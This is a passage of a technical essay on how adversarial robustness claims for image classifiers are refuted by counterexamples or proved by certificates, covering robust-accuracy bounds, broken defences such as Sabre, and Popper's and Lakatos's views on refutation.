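# Refuting and proving adversarial robustness claims: single counterexamples, bounds and Popper's asymmetry

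## What a robustness claim says

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus", from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers that are set during training. Researchers evaluate a classifier on a test set of images that people have labelled and that were not used in training. The share it labels correctly is its ordinary accuracy, also called clean or standard accuracy.

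Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label images correctly when somebody alters them on purpose. A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the correct label to every altered version within a stated limit.

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye altered a photograph of a cat so that Inception v3 would mislabel it. Inception v3 is a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Its input is a picture of 299 × 299 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 268,203 numbers between 0 and 1. The network labelled the original photograph correctly. Athalye arbitrarily chose the label "guacamole" and repeated two steps a hundred times: he shifted the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the network's probability for guacamole, then pulled back any number that had moved more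 than 2/255 from its original value. The altered photograph looks the same as the original, but the network labels it "guacamole", with a probability of about 99%, judging by the last error figure his program printed. An input that has been altered within set limits and is wrongly labelled is called an adversarial example.

### The perturbation set

The guacamole cat is one altered image, and a robustness claim covers a great many at once. The perturbation set is the collection of all altered versions of one input that the claim covers. Write x for the original input and B(x) for its perturbation set. The most common choice for images is:

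B(x) is the set of all x′ in which every number lies between 0 and 1 and differs from the matching number in x by at most ε.

The max-norm (or ℓ∞) perturbation set of radius ε allows any change whose largest single component is at most ε, so every pixel may change at once as long as none changes by more than ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each value go up or down by up to eight steps. The changes to Athalye's cat are at most two steps, well within that limit.

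Such a set is too large to check one image at a time. A colour value that is not near the end of its range can move up by one to eight steps, move down by one to eight steps, or stay the same, which gives 17 options. The set for a picture with 268,203 values can therefore contain up to 17 to the power of 268,203 images, a number with about 330,000 digits.

An ε also means little without its scale. The best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attacked GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007, the size of a single step in an 8-bit image after conversion to GoogLeNet's input range. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

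A robustness claim assumes that everything in B(x) has the same correct label as x. This is reasonable only if no change of size ε could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else, and Croce and colleagues report that the field chose its usual thresholds with this in mind. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) mention other possible perturbation sets in *Lecture 11*, such as small rotations and translations. A rotated photograph generally lies outside the max-norm set, because rotation changes many pixels by a lot. When Athalye rotated his adversarial cat image by 22.5 degrees, the network no longer labelled it guacamole. The original finding still holds, because the unrotated image is in B(x) and the network misclassifies it.

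### The claim for one input

Let f(x′) be the label that the classifier gives to x′. The pointwise robustness claim for an input x with correct label y is a universal statement:

for all x′ in B(x), f(x′) = y.

Its negation is an existential one:

there exists an x′ in B(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, build their method on this pair, which they write in terms of scores. A classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest. In their version the claim holds if the correct label has the top score at every permitted x′, and it fails if some permitted x′ gives another label a strictly higher score. (An exact tie for the top satisfies neither condition, which probably matters very little in practice.)

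One x′ is enough to prove the existential statement, and anyone who has the classifier can confirm the proof by checking that x′ is within the limits and running the classifier on it once. The universal statement needs an argument that covers every member of B(x), so correct labels on a large sample don't prove it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Athalye's program needed only a hundred steps to find its image because it used the network's own arithmetic to move towards an error.

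An unchanged image belongs to its own perturbation set, so the pointwise claim is already false if the classifier gets x itself wrong. Papers differ on whether the term "adversarial example" applies in that case. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for images that the classifier gets right before any change, while some papers, as Carlini and colleagues point out, count any x′ whose label differs from that of x. This choice does not affect whether the pointwise claim is true, because the claim compares every label with y, not with the label the classifier gave the original.

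### From one input to a test set

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the pointwise robustness claim is true. For n test images, give image i the value rᵢ = 1 if its claim is true and rᵢ = 0 if it is false. Then:

robust accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

Robust accuracy is an average over images, not over the variants of each image. An image scores 0 whether the model misclassifies all of its astronomically many permitted variants or just one. A robust accuracy of 60% therefore means that 60% of the test images keep their correct label under every permitted change. It does not mean that an attacker who tries one change on one image has a 40% chance of success. The figure describes only these n images, and extending it to others requires the usual statistical reasoning about samples. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because an image that the model mislabels before any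 change also scores 0.

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Tjeng and colleagues call this quantity "adversarial accuracy". Many papers and leaderboards use "robust accuracy" for the accuracy measured under an attack, which is a different quantity.

Researchers make this substitution because they usually can't compute the true number. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for max-norm sets, even when the network has a single layer. This means no known method has a running time that stays manageable in the worst case as networks grow. Researchers instead bound the number from above and below.

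### Attacks, certificates and threat models

An attack searches a perturbation set for an adversarial example. Athalye's two repeated steps are one such attack, a version of projected gradient descent. A successful attack returns a specific x′, which shows that the pointwise claim for that input is false. If the attack fails, the claim may be true, or the search may have missed an adversarial example.

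A certificate is a proof that one input's perturbation set contains no adversarial example. A verifier is a program that produces certificates by reasoning about the network's arithmetic over all of B(x) at once. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, require a verifier to be sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example. Their definition also allows probabilistic verifiers, which may break this rule with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. A sound verifier may still often fail to certify inputs that are robust. A complete verifier, given enough time, returns either a certificate or an adversarial example for every input.

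Attacks and verifiers both estimate the worst-case margin, which is the smallest value, over all x′ in B(x) and all rival labels, of the correct label's score minus the rival's score. If this margin is above zero, the pointwise claim is true. An attack computes the difference at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is at or above the true minimum. A typical verifier computes a lower bound on the difference, and that bound is often below the true minimum. Suppose the lowest margin that any attack has found for some image is +0.3 and the best proven lower bound is −0.2. The true minimum lies between them and could be on either side of zero, so the image is an undecided input, with neither a known adversarial example nor a certificate.

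A threat model is the stated set of limits on what the attacker may change, know and aim for. In the cases above, the perturbation set fixes what the attacker may change, and the attacker aims for any wrong label. The aim can differ in other settings. For example, Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, one who knows the network completely. The pointwise claim doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, because if B(x) contains no adversarial example, no attacker can find one there. But knowledge matters when judging attacks, because a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness if the attacker could not see inside the network than if they could.

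Carlini and colleagues judge that, without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. A developer who claims robustness to "small changes" without specifying ε can dismiss any counterexample by saying the change was too big. If the claim sets no limits at all, an attacker can refute it by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of guacamole.

### The two-sided inequality

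Two measurable quantities follow from these definitions. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the attacks tried found no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. Robust accuracy lies between them:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

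Let cᵢ be 1 if image i counts towards certified accuracy and 0 otherwise, and define aᵢ the same way for accuracy under attack. If cᵢ = 1, there is a proof that the pointwise claim is true, so rᵢ = 1. Hence cᵢ ≤ rᵢ. If rᵢ = 1, the classifier labels the original correctly and B(xᵢ) contains no adversarial example, so no attack can have found one and aᵢ = 1. Hence rᵢ ≤ aᵢ. Summing over all the images and dividing by n gives the inequality.

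The argument requires that the verifier is sound, that the attacks report only genuine adversarial examples, and that all three quantities refer to the same classifier, test images and perturbation set. The inequality holds even if the attacks or the verifier are weak, although a weak attack leaves the upper figure too high and a weak verifier leaves the lower figure too low.

Suppose we test a classifier on ten images. It misclassifies one without any perturbation, and an attack finds adversarial examples for three more, so the pointwise claims for these four images are false. A verifier certifies five others. For the last image, the attack finds no adversarial example and the verifier reaches no conclusion.

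| Images | Has a certificate (c) | Claim is true (r) | Survives the attack (a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 refuted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 certified | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 undecided | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Share of the ten | 50% | 50% or 60% | 60% |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%, certified accuracy is 50% and accuracy under attack is 60%. Robust accuracy is either 50% or 60%, depending on whether the undecided image is robust. The gap between these two bounds equals the share of undecided inputs.

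*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives the same ordering under the names "certified" and "empirical" robust accuracy, with the remark that the empirical figure must be greater. The two can also be equal, as Tjeng and colleagues showed for a classifier of handwritten digits at an ε of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others, so all three accuracies were 95.62%.

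Larger networks rarely allow this. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at an ε of 8/255, the gap between the bounds varies widely. What the leaderboard calls "robust accuracy" is accuracy under attack, which is the upper bound. A five-layer network with an ordinary accuracy of 44.73% scores 32.64% under attack and has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. A network with standard training scores 94.78% on ordinary images and 0.0% under attack, so its robust accuracy is known to be 0.0% without any certificate. The top entry has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and scores 73.71% under attack, but no certified figure is listed. Going by the leaderboard alone, its robust accuracy could be anything from 0 to 73.71%.

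The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that no finite number of observations can verify a universal law, but a single contrary observation can falsify it. A pointwise robustness claim is also universal, yet it can sometimes be proved. How far, then, does Popper's asymmetry describe the gap between what attacks refute and what certificates establish?

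## Working out what would refute a given claim

One adversarial example refutes a pointwise claim, but papers rarely make them. They usually report percentages, recommend training methods or report that attackers failed, and refuting each of these takes different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| The classifier is robust on this image | One adversarial example for the image |
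| Robust accuracy on these 10,000 images is at least 95% | Failures on 501 different images |
| Robust accuracy on all images of this kind is at least 95% | A random sample with so many failures that bad luck is a poor explanation |
| This training method makes models robust | No single input; the claim first needs a more exact wording |
| No attacker with at most 1,000 tries can fool the classifier | An attack that does so within 1,000 tries |

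### Counting counterexamples

The claim in the second row allows 500 failures, so it is false once 501 of the pointwise claims are false. Ordinary errors count towards that total. Suppose the classifier mislabels 189 images before anyone alters them. An attacker then needs adversarial examples for 501 − 189 = 312 of the others. Each one lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 1/10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. The first 311 lower it from 98.11% to exactly 95.00%, which is still consistent with the claim, and the 312th lowers it to 94.99%, which refutes the claim.

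The 312 counterexamples must come from different test images, and there may not be that many to find. Tjeng and colleagues settled the pointwise claim for each of their 10,000 handwritten digits and found it false for only 438. A refutation that needs 501 failures would be 63 short, and further searching could not find them because every image has already been settled.

Small differences in wording change what would refute a claim. "Robust accuracy is 95%", read literally, is an equality, so certificates for 9,501 images would refute it too. "95% accuracy under attack A" reports an experiment, and only a rerun of A with a different result would contradict it, not a stronger attack. Readers tend to take the report as a claim about robust accuracy, though, and Carlini and colleagues treat it as one. If a defence claimed 99% and later work reduced the figure to 80%, they want later papers to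 cite 80%, and they call the original result wrong.

### Populations and methods

A claim about all images of some kind is harder to contradict. If the classifier were robust on exactly 95% of them, a random sample of 10,000 would contain 501 or more failures nearly half the time because of sampling error. Many more failures than that would be strong evidence against the claim, but no single image could refute it. Certificates have a similar limitation. Carlini and colleagues point out that existing proofs cover a specific set of examples and establish nothing about any others, even though people care about the others.

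A single input does even less to refute the claim "This method makes models robust." An adversarial example is an error of one trained model, while the claim is about a procedure that can produce any number of models. The developer can make the claim testable by stating it precisely. For example, "Every model trained this way on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of at least 50% at an ε of 8/255" is false if one such model fails on more than half the test images at that ε. If the developer claims only that such models usually reach this accuracy, the claim is a statistical one about training runs.

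To refute "model A has a higher robust accuracy than model B", a critic must show that the upper bound on A's robust accuracy is no higher than the lower bound on B's. Attacking A only lowers A's upper bound, so the critic also needs a lower bound for B, unless the attack brings A down to zero. If B is an ordinary network that scores 0.0% under attack, the claim is weak, because a single image certified for A would make it true.

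### When a claim about attackers is a claim about images

"No attack succeeds against this classifier" is worded as a claim about procedures. It reduces to the pointwise claim if the classifier is deterministic (it always gives the same input the same label) and the attacker has complete knowledge of it and unlimited time.

An attack on x can succeed exactly when B(x) contains an adversarial example. A successful attack outputs one, some x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y, so the pointwise claim is false. Conversely, suppose that such an x′ exists. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so B(x) has finitely many members, and an attacker who has the classifier can run it on each of them until they find x′. For a photograph this would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the claim covers slow attacks too. Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating defences with this attacker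 in mind, an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack needs. To refute the claim, a critic only has to present the image, however they found it.

This stops working once the claim limits what the attacker knows or can spend. Take "no attacker who sees only the output labels, and who runs the classifier at most 1,000 times, can find an adversarial example for x". The universal statement is now:

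for every procedure A that keeps within the limits, the output of A is not an adversarial example for x.

A claim of robustness against a limited attacker can be true of a classifier with many adversarial examples, provided that they are hard to find. An image found with full access to the network proves that an adversarial example exists, but not that the limited attacker could have found it. To refute the claim, a critic has to present a procedure for finding one and show that it kept within the attacker's limits. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks without access to a network's internals may well need more than 100,000 runs, so a cap of 1,000 could stop many of them without removing a single adversarial example. Robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse.

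Taken literally, the limited claim is false for any fixed classifier that has an adversarial example x′, because the procedure "output x′" produces one with no access and almost no time. A sensible version has to exclude procedures with the answer built in. One way is to give the classifier a secret that the attacker can't know beforehand, as cryptographers do with keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both requirements, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The test of an attack is then how often it succeeds over many draws of the secret.

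Randomness also changes the claim about images. If the classifier can label the same x′ differently on different runs, f(x′) has no single value, and the developer has to state a rate, such as "every member of B(x) gets the correct label at least 90% of the time". This is still a claim about individual points, but one wrong label no longer refutes it. The critic must run the classifier many times on one x′ and show that its error rate there is above 10%.

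### What the threat model has to settle

Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence because a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. They say that claims without a threat model are "often" unfalsifiable or trivially refuted. The qualifier "often" seems right, because a claim that doesn't state ε can still be tested in practice if its benchmark has one customary value.

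Limits on computing time deserve particular suspicion. Carlini and colleagues observe that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps of a search like Athalye's but not 1,000, and add that a threat model must not dictate the attacker's approach. A claim that holds only against 100-step searches is falsifiable, but the attacker it describes probably doesn't exist.

A critic's counterexample must also fall within the claim's stated limits. Suppose a paper claims that its defence is robust to changes with an ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most 1.5. An adversarial example that changes every value by up to 0.1 may lie far outside that limit, since the norm can reach about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Carlini and colleagues consider such a finding useful because it shows that the defence may have little practical value, but they do not count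 it as a break.

### Claims that arithmetic refutes

Some claims would be false for any classifier. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, examines a paper that reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST under a max-norm attack with an ε of 0.5. MNIST is a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

Every pixel in these images lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so none is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The solid grey image is therefore in the perturbation set of every test image at an ε of 0.5. If the classifier labels the grey image "3", that image is an adversarial example for every test image that is not a 3, so robust accuracy can't exceed the share of 3s. Whichever label the classifier assigns, robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit. Choosing the label at random doesn't raise this limit, because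 the expected accuracy on the grey image is then a weighted average of the ten digits' shares, which is no higher than the largest of them.

Carlini puts the ceiling at 10%, which would be exact if all ten digits were equally common, but the standard MNIST test set has slightly more ones than other digits. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017) lists 1,135 ones among the 10,000 test images. The label shares in *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) confirm that 1 is the most common digit, at about 11%, while each of the others makes up 10% or less. The ceiling is therefore 11.35%. One grey image refutes at least 8,865 pointwise claims, and the reported 60% is still impossible.

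The 60% claim is still refuted, because it covers every image in the perturbation set, including the grey square. A developer could object that a grey square is not a 7, so a classifier that calls it something else has made no mistake. That is a good reason not to claim robustness at an ε of 0.5, where the set contains images with no digit in them.

The same reasoning can work at smaller ε. If two test images with different labels differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, their average lies in both perturbation sets. A deterministic classifier gives that average only one label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two images. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for ℓ2 distance on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so any claim of median robustness above 9 must be false.

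Carlini found more impossible figures. The paper with the 60% claim also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under one. Its developers explained that the defence removes noise from its inputs. But an attacker can leave the image unchanged and hold accuracy to 83%, so the attack that produced the 94% was weaker than no attack. Another paper, published a year earlier at the same security conference, reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time with an ε of 2.5. Pixel values span a range of 1, so an ε of 1 or more lets an attacker replace any image with any other. Robust accuracy is then zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. The same paper also claimed robustness to an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of the pixels, which contain nearly all of a typical MNIST digit.

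None of this refutes a claim at an ε of 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST. But an impossible result at 0.5 is a reason to distrust the evaluation that produced it, including its results at smaller ε. That distrust was justified for the first paper. Carlini changed one line of the code and the model's accuracy fell to 0%, and he later broke two repaired versions.

### A contest that one error could decide

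In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues designed a contest around a claim that a single image could refute. The defender submits a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The claim is that the model never labels an unambiguous picture of a bird "bicycle" or an unambiguous picture of a bicycle "bird". The picture doesn't have to be within some distance ε of an original image, so the claim is far broader than the usual one, which covers only perturbations of test images, a vanishing fraction of all possible images.

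Without an original image, there is also no existing label to use, so human judges decide what a picture shows. At least three judges look at each submitted image, and it counts only if all of them are certain of the answer. The bird or bicycle must fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and drawings and toys don't count. Defenders can appeal to a review board. A model that always abstains never makes a confident mistake, so to be eligible, a model must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. It may abstain on anything an attacker sends.

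Attackers get the full code and the trained model because Brown and colleagues want models that make no confident mistakes, rather than models whose mistakes are hard to find. This is again the distinction between points and procedures. One confident error breaks a defence. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half the prize pool, but its survival would show only that nobody found an error in that time.

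*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, September 2018) announced a contest that would start with a warm-up against a fixed set of attacks, with prizes only after somebody had conclusively beaten those. The organisers expected uninteresting solutions to the warm-up and wrote one themselves. It adds random noise to each input and outputs only 0 or 1 instead of probabilities, which completely stopped two of the three attacks. One of them follows the boundary between the labels, which the noise keeps shifting. The other estimates how small changes affect the probabilities, which the 0s and 1s hide. The third attack just tries many rotations and shifts, so the trick doesn't work on it.

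The leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on every warm-up attack, with abstention allowed on a fifth of the images. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet had scored 1.6% on one of the attacks. In a status note dated April 2020 on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The index records the last code change in September 2020, and its list of issues shows that users later asked whether the organisers had abandoned the contest. The 100% entry beat a fixed list of attacks, but nothing in these records shows that the prize phase began or that the entry ever faced the open challenge, in which one picture of a bird could have defeated it.

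## Checking a counterexample and deciding what it refutes

A critic who offers an image as a counterexample is making a claim too, and other people can check it. The check has four parts:

1. The altered image lies in the perturbation set, after clipping and after rounding to values that an image file can hold.
2. The exact model that the claim describes mislabels the image on a fresh run.
3. The altered image still shows what the original showed.
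4. The claim covers the original image. If a developer reported a figure for the first 1,000 test images, an adversarial example for some other image leaves that figure as it was.

### Pixel values

Attacks usually work with decimal fractions, while an ordinary image file holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. Converting from one to the other can push an image out of its perturbation set. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues give some of their CIFAR-10 results at an ε of 8/255 and others at 0.031. On the 0-to-255 scale, 0.031 is 7.905, so it rules out a change of eight, which 8/255 allows.

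Suppose an attack with an ε of 0.031 changes three colour values by the full amount:

| Original value | After the attack | After clipping to 0–255 | Nearest whole value | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 107.905 | 107.905 | 108 | 8 steps (0.0314) |
| 250 | 257.905 | 255 | 255 | 5 steps (0.0196) |
| 3 | −4.905 | 0 | 0 | 3 steps (0.0118) |

Clipping handles the 250 and the 3. The 100 becomes 108, which is over the limit, and one such value among the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image puts the whole image outside the set. The critic should round towards the original instead, to 107, for a change of seven steps (0.0275). If ε is exactly 8/255, rounding to the nearest whole value never crosses the limits, because they are a whole number of steps from the original.

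Papers usually define the perturbation set to include every value between 0 and 1 that is close enough to the original, so an unrounded image can be a valid counterexample. But a developer may reply that the system only reads image files with whole values. An image with whole values inside the limit is valid in both cases, so it is the better one to publish. Rounding can remove the error that the attack found, so the critic should round the image before running the classifier on it.

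### The exact model

The critic then loads the saved image and runs the complete published system on it, including any step that cleans up the input and any detector that can reject it. One defence that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked rejects images with unusual class scores, and a rejected image does not count as misclassified. They therefore had to build images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images from other classes.

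A model retrained from the paper's description is a different function with its own errors, so an adversarial example for it is a good reason to suspect the original model but doesn't refute a claim about the original. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release the trained model they evaluated, along with a one-line script that runs the full defence on a given input. Without released code, critics have to rebuild the defence. The team that examined the defences from one 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

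Checking a counterexample requires a fresh run of the model because the attack program may hold a modified copy, for example one with a component switched off. Recording the hardware and software also helps, since two computers can round arithmetic differently and give a borderline image different labels.

It doesn't matter how the critic found the image. Anyone can refute "91 is prime" by multiplying 7 by 13, whether they calculated the factors or guessed them. Likewise, the negation of a pointwise claim concerns only an image and a classifier. The critic may edit the image by hand, attack a substitute model, or disable part of the defence during the search, as long as the complete defence mislabels the final image. The search matters only when the claim is about a limited attacker, because that claim is about the search itself.

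### Whether the right answer has changed

The cat image that was misclassified as guacamole still clearly showed a cat. At larger values of ε, a perturbation can change the correct label, so the label needs checking. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for the reverse of the usual adversarial example, a small change that alters what people see but not the classifier's output, and called it an invariance-based adversarial example. One of their examples turns a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and classifiers that are too insensitive to such changes still classify the image as a 3.

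Their program took 100 random digits from the MNIST test set. For each one, it searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used that image to guide the change. It didn't use any classifier, because human labels are expensive and the same images had to be used to test all the models. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

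Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on the same new digit. The judges were reliable on the unaltered images: they agreed unanimously on 98 out of 100. The share of altered images that changed digit was:

| | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered by the program | 21% | 37% |
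| Altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

So even at the usual 0.3, the assumption that B(x) has a single correct label fails for at least a fifth of the digits, give or take sampling error. The true share may be higher, because a failed attempt doesn't show that the set contains no other digit. Carlini illustrates the 0.3 limit with a 7 whose pixels he has brightened, darkened and mixed by that amount, and it looks like a 7 each time. Those pictures are accurate, but the assumption is a universal statement about B(x), so three examples don't establish it.

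A certificate doesn't help here, and at a large ε it does harm. Zhang and colleagues built a classifier and proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, it gives the test label to every image within an ε of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of the program's images at that ε. It gave 96% of them their original label but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the judges on 12%, which is no better than guessing.

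Suppose that x is a 3 with a certificate, and that people read some x₁ in B(x) as a 5. The certificate covers x₁, so it guarantees that f(x₁) = 3, which is wrong. Neither a better verifier nor better training could avoid this, because any classifier that satisfies the pointwise claim at this ε must call that 5 a 3. If the digits altered by hand are typical, at least 75% of the test images (87 + 88 − 100) have both a certificate and a neighbour on which the certificate guarantees a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but deny that it delivers 87% robust accuracy in any sense that a user would care about.

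Ordinary networks did better on these images than robust ones. Among the program's successful changes at an ε of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with the judges on 51%, while a defence called Binary-ABS, which had scored 60% under attack at that ε, agreed on 8%. A classifier that ignores real differences between digits can still score well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset may contain none of the in-between shapes that would expose the problem. A network can then rely on crude cues, such as the number of bright pixels. This number helps to predict an 8 in this dataset, even after changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

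The usual limits for colour photographs, 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, look safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet label, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. Both changes are well above the usual limits. Still, no single ε fits every change, because a classifier should react to some changes and ignore others of the same size. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19, while random noise of the same norm was imperceptible.

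To prove that the label never changes within B(x), a developer would need a formula for the true label, and anyone who had one wouldn't need a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues make a related argument about distances. If somebody had a measure under which images with the same label are always closer together than images with different labels, they could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

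So this part of the check depends on people. To make it fair, the tester sets the required level of agreement beforehand, then shows several judges the altered image mixed in with unaltered ones, but not the original or the classifier's answer. If the judges see a new digit or can't agree on one, the image still contradicts the claim as worded, just as the grey square did at an ε of 0.5. But it then shows that ε was badly chosen, and the classifier may have made no mistake.

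### What falls and what may stand

An image that passes all four parts of the check refutes one pointwise claim, for one model and one input. If an attack lowers a model's robust accuracy from 50% to 30%, it refutes the claim "at least 50%" but not "at least 25%", which a better attack could still refute.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in their work on adaptive attacks. They chose the defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and tested each under the limits that its own developers had stated. Before submitting their paper, they contacted the developers of all thirteen and offered code or adversarial examples so that the developers could verify the results. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply. This is the attackers' own account, but any of the twelve could have contradicted it publicly. There was probably so little argument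 because a developer who receives the images can check whether the attack works by running the model on them.

Accepting that an attack works doesn't mean abandoning the method. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this must support it with a strong evaluation. One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the k largest values in each layer of a network to zero. For a CIFAR-10 model that combined it with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, which leaves almost no weaker robustness claim to defend for that model. The result doesn't refute adversarial training, because the same training without k-Winners-Take-All gave a more robust model.

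A claim that a defence is an improvement can also lose its support without being refuted. Another of the thirteen defences was meant to stop attackers who change only a few pixels. The new attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended model. This removes the evidence that the defence helps, but it doesn't prove that the defence is useless, because both numbers come from attacks and the smallest change that would work might be lower in either case.

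### Sabre and its repairs

The argument over Sabre, the defence behind the impossible 60% at an ε of 0.5, went on for much longer. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it in *Sabre* at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. Sabre filters and reconstructs each image before classifying it.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced Sabre's high scores to a bug in the evaluation code. An attack like Athalye's needs a gradient, which gives the direction to shift each number. Carlini and colleagues explain that when a processing step has no useful gradient, an attacker can run the step normally but substitute an approximate gradient. Sabre's evaluation code did this for the filtering step, using a wrapper called BPDA, although the step's own gradient would have worked better. When Carlini removed the wrapper from one line, accuracy under attack fell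 to 0%.

The wrapper affects only the gradient, so the classifier gives the same answer to any given image with or without it. The images that Carlini found are therefore adversarial examples for the code as released, not just for a version he altered. These images refute the claim, which a bug in the evaluation would not do by itself.

According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. It contained a component that the paper didn't mention, which they said they had left out because it wasn't fundamental to the method and space was limited in a conference paper. Carlini accepts that released code can have bugs, but he thinks this explanation contradicts itself. Sabre would still be secure without the component if it were unnecessary, but it isn't, so the paper should have described the component. "Fundamental"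 could perhaps mean central to the paper's new idea, which a component needed for security might not be. Carlini's objection to the omission would still hold, because nobody could reproduce the result without knowing about the component.

The new component rounds its input to one decimal place or to whole numbers, depending on ε. Rounding usually leaves an attack without a useful gradient, so this time the attack did need the wrapper, which the code had left out. Carlini added it by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell below baseline.

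The developers then told him that the repair needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini writes that he emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and asked the conference's programme chairs for help. He had received nothing by 6 May 2024, when he published his account. New code arrived later that month, with a 300-line patch that the paper again didn't document. He commented out one line during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

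Each revision was a different program, so breaking the first version didn't refute the second, and Carlini had to attack it separately. Nor could a revision that resisted every attack have vindicated the published figures, unless those figures had come from that revision. A dated copy of the program used in the original experiments would show whether they had.

### Redefinitions, missing conditions and new claims

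Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, examined replies to counterexamples in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about solids with flat faces. The characters start from the conjecture that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then one character presents a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

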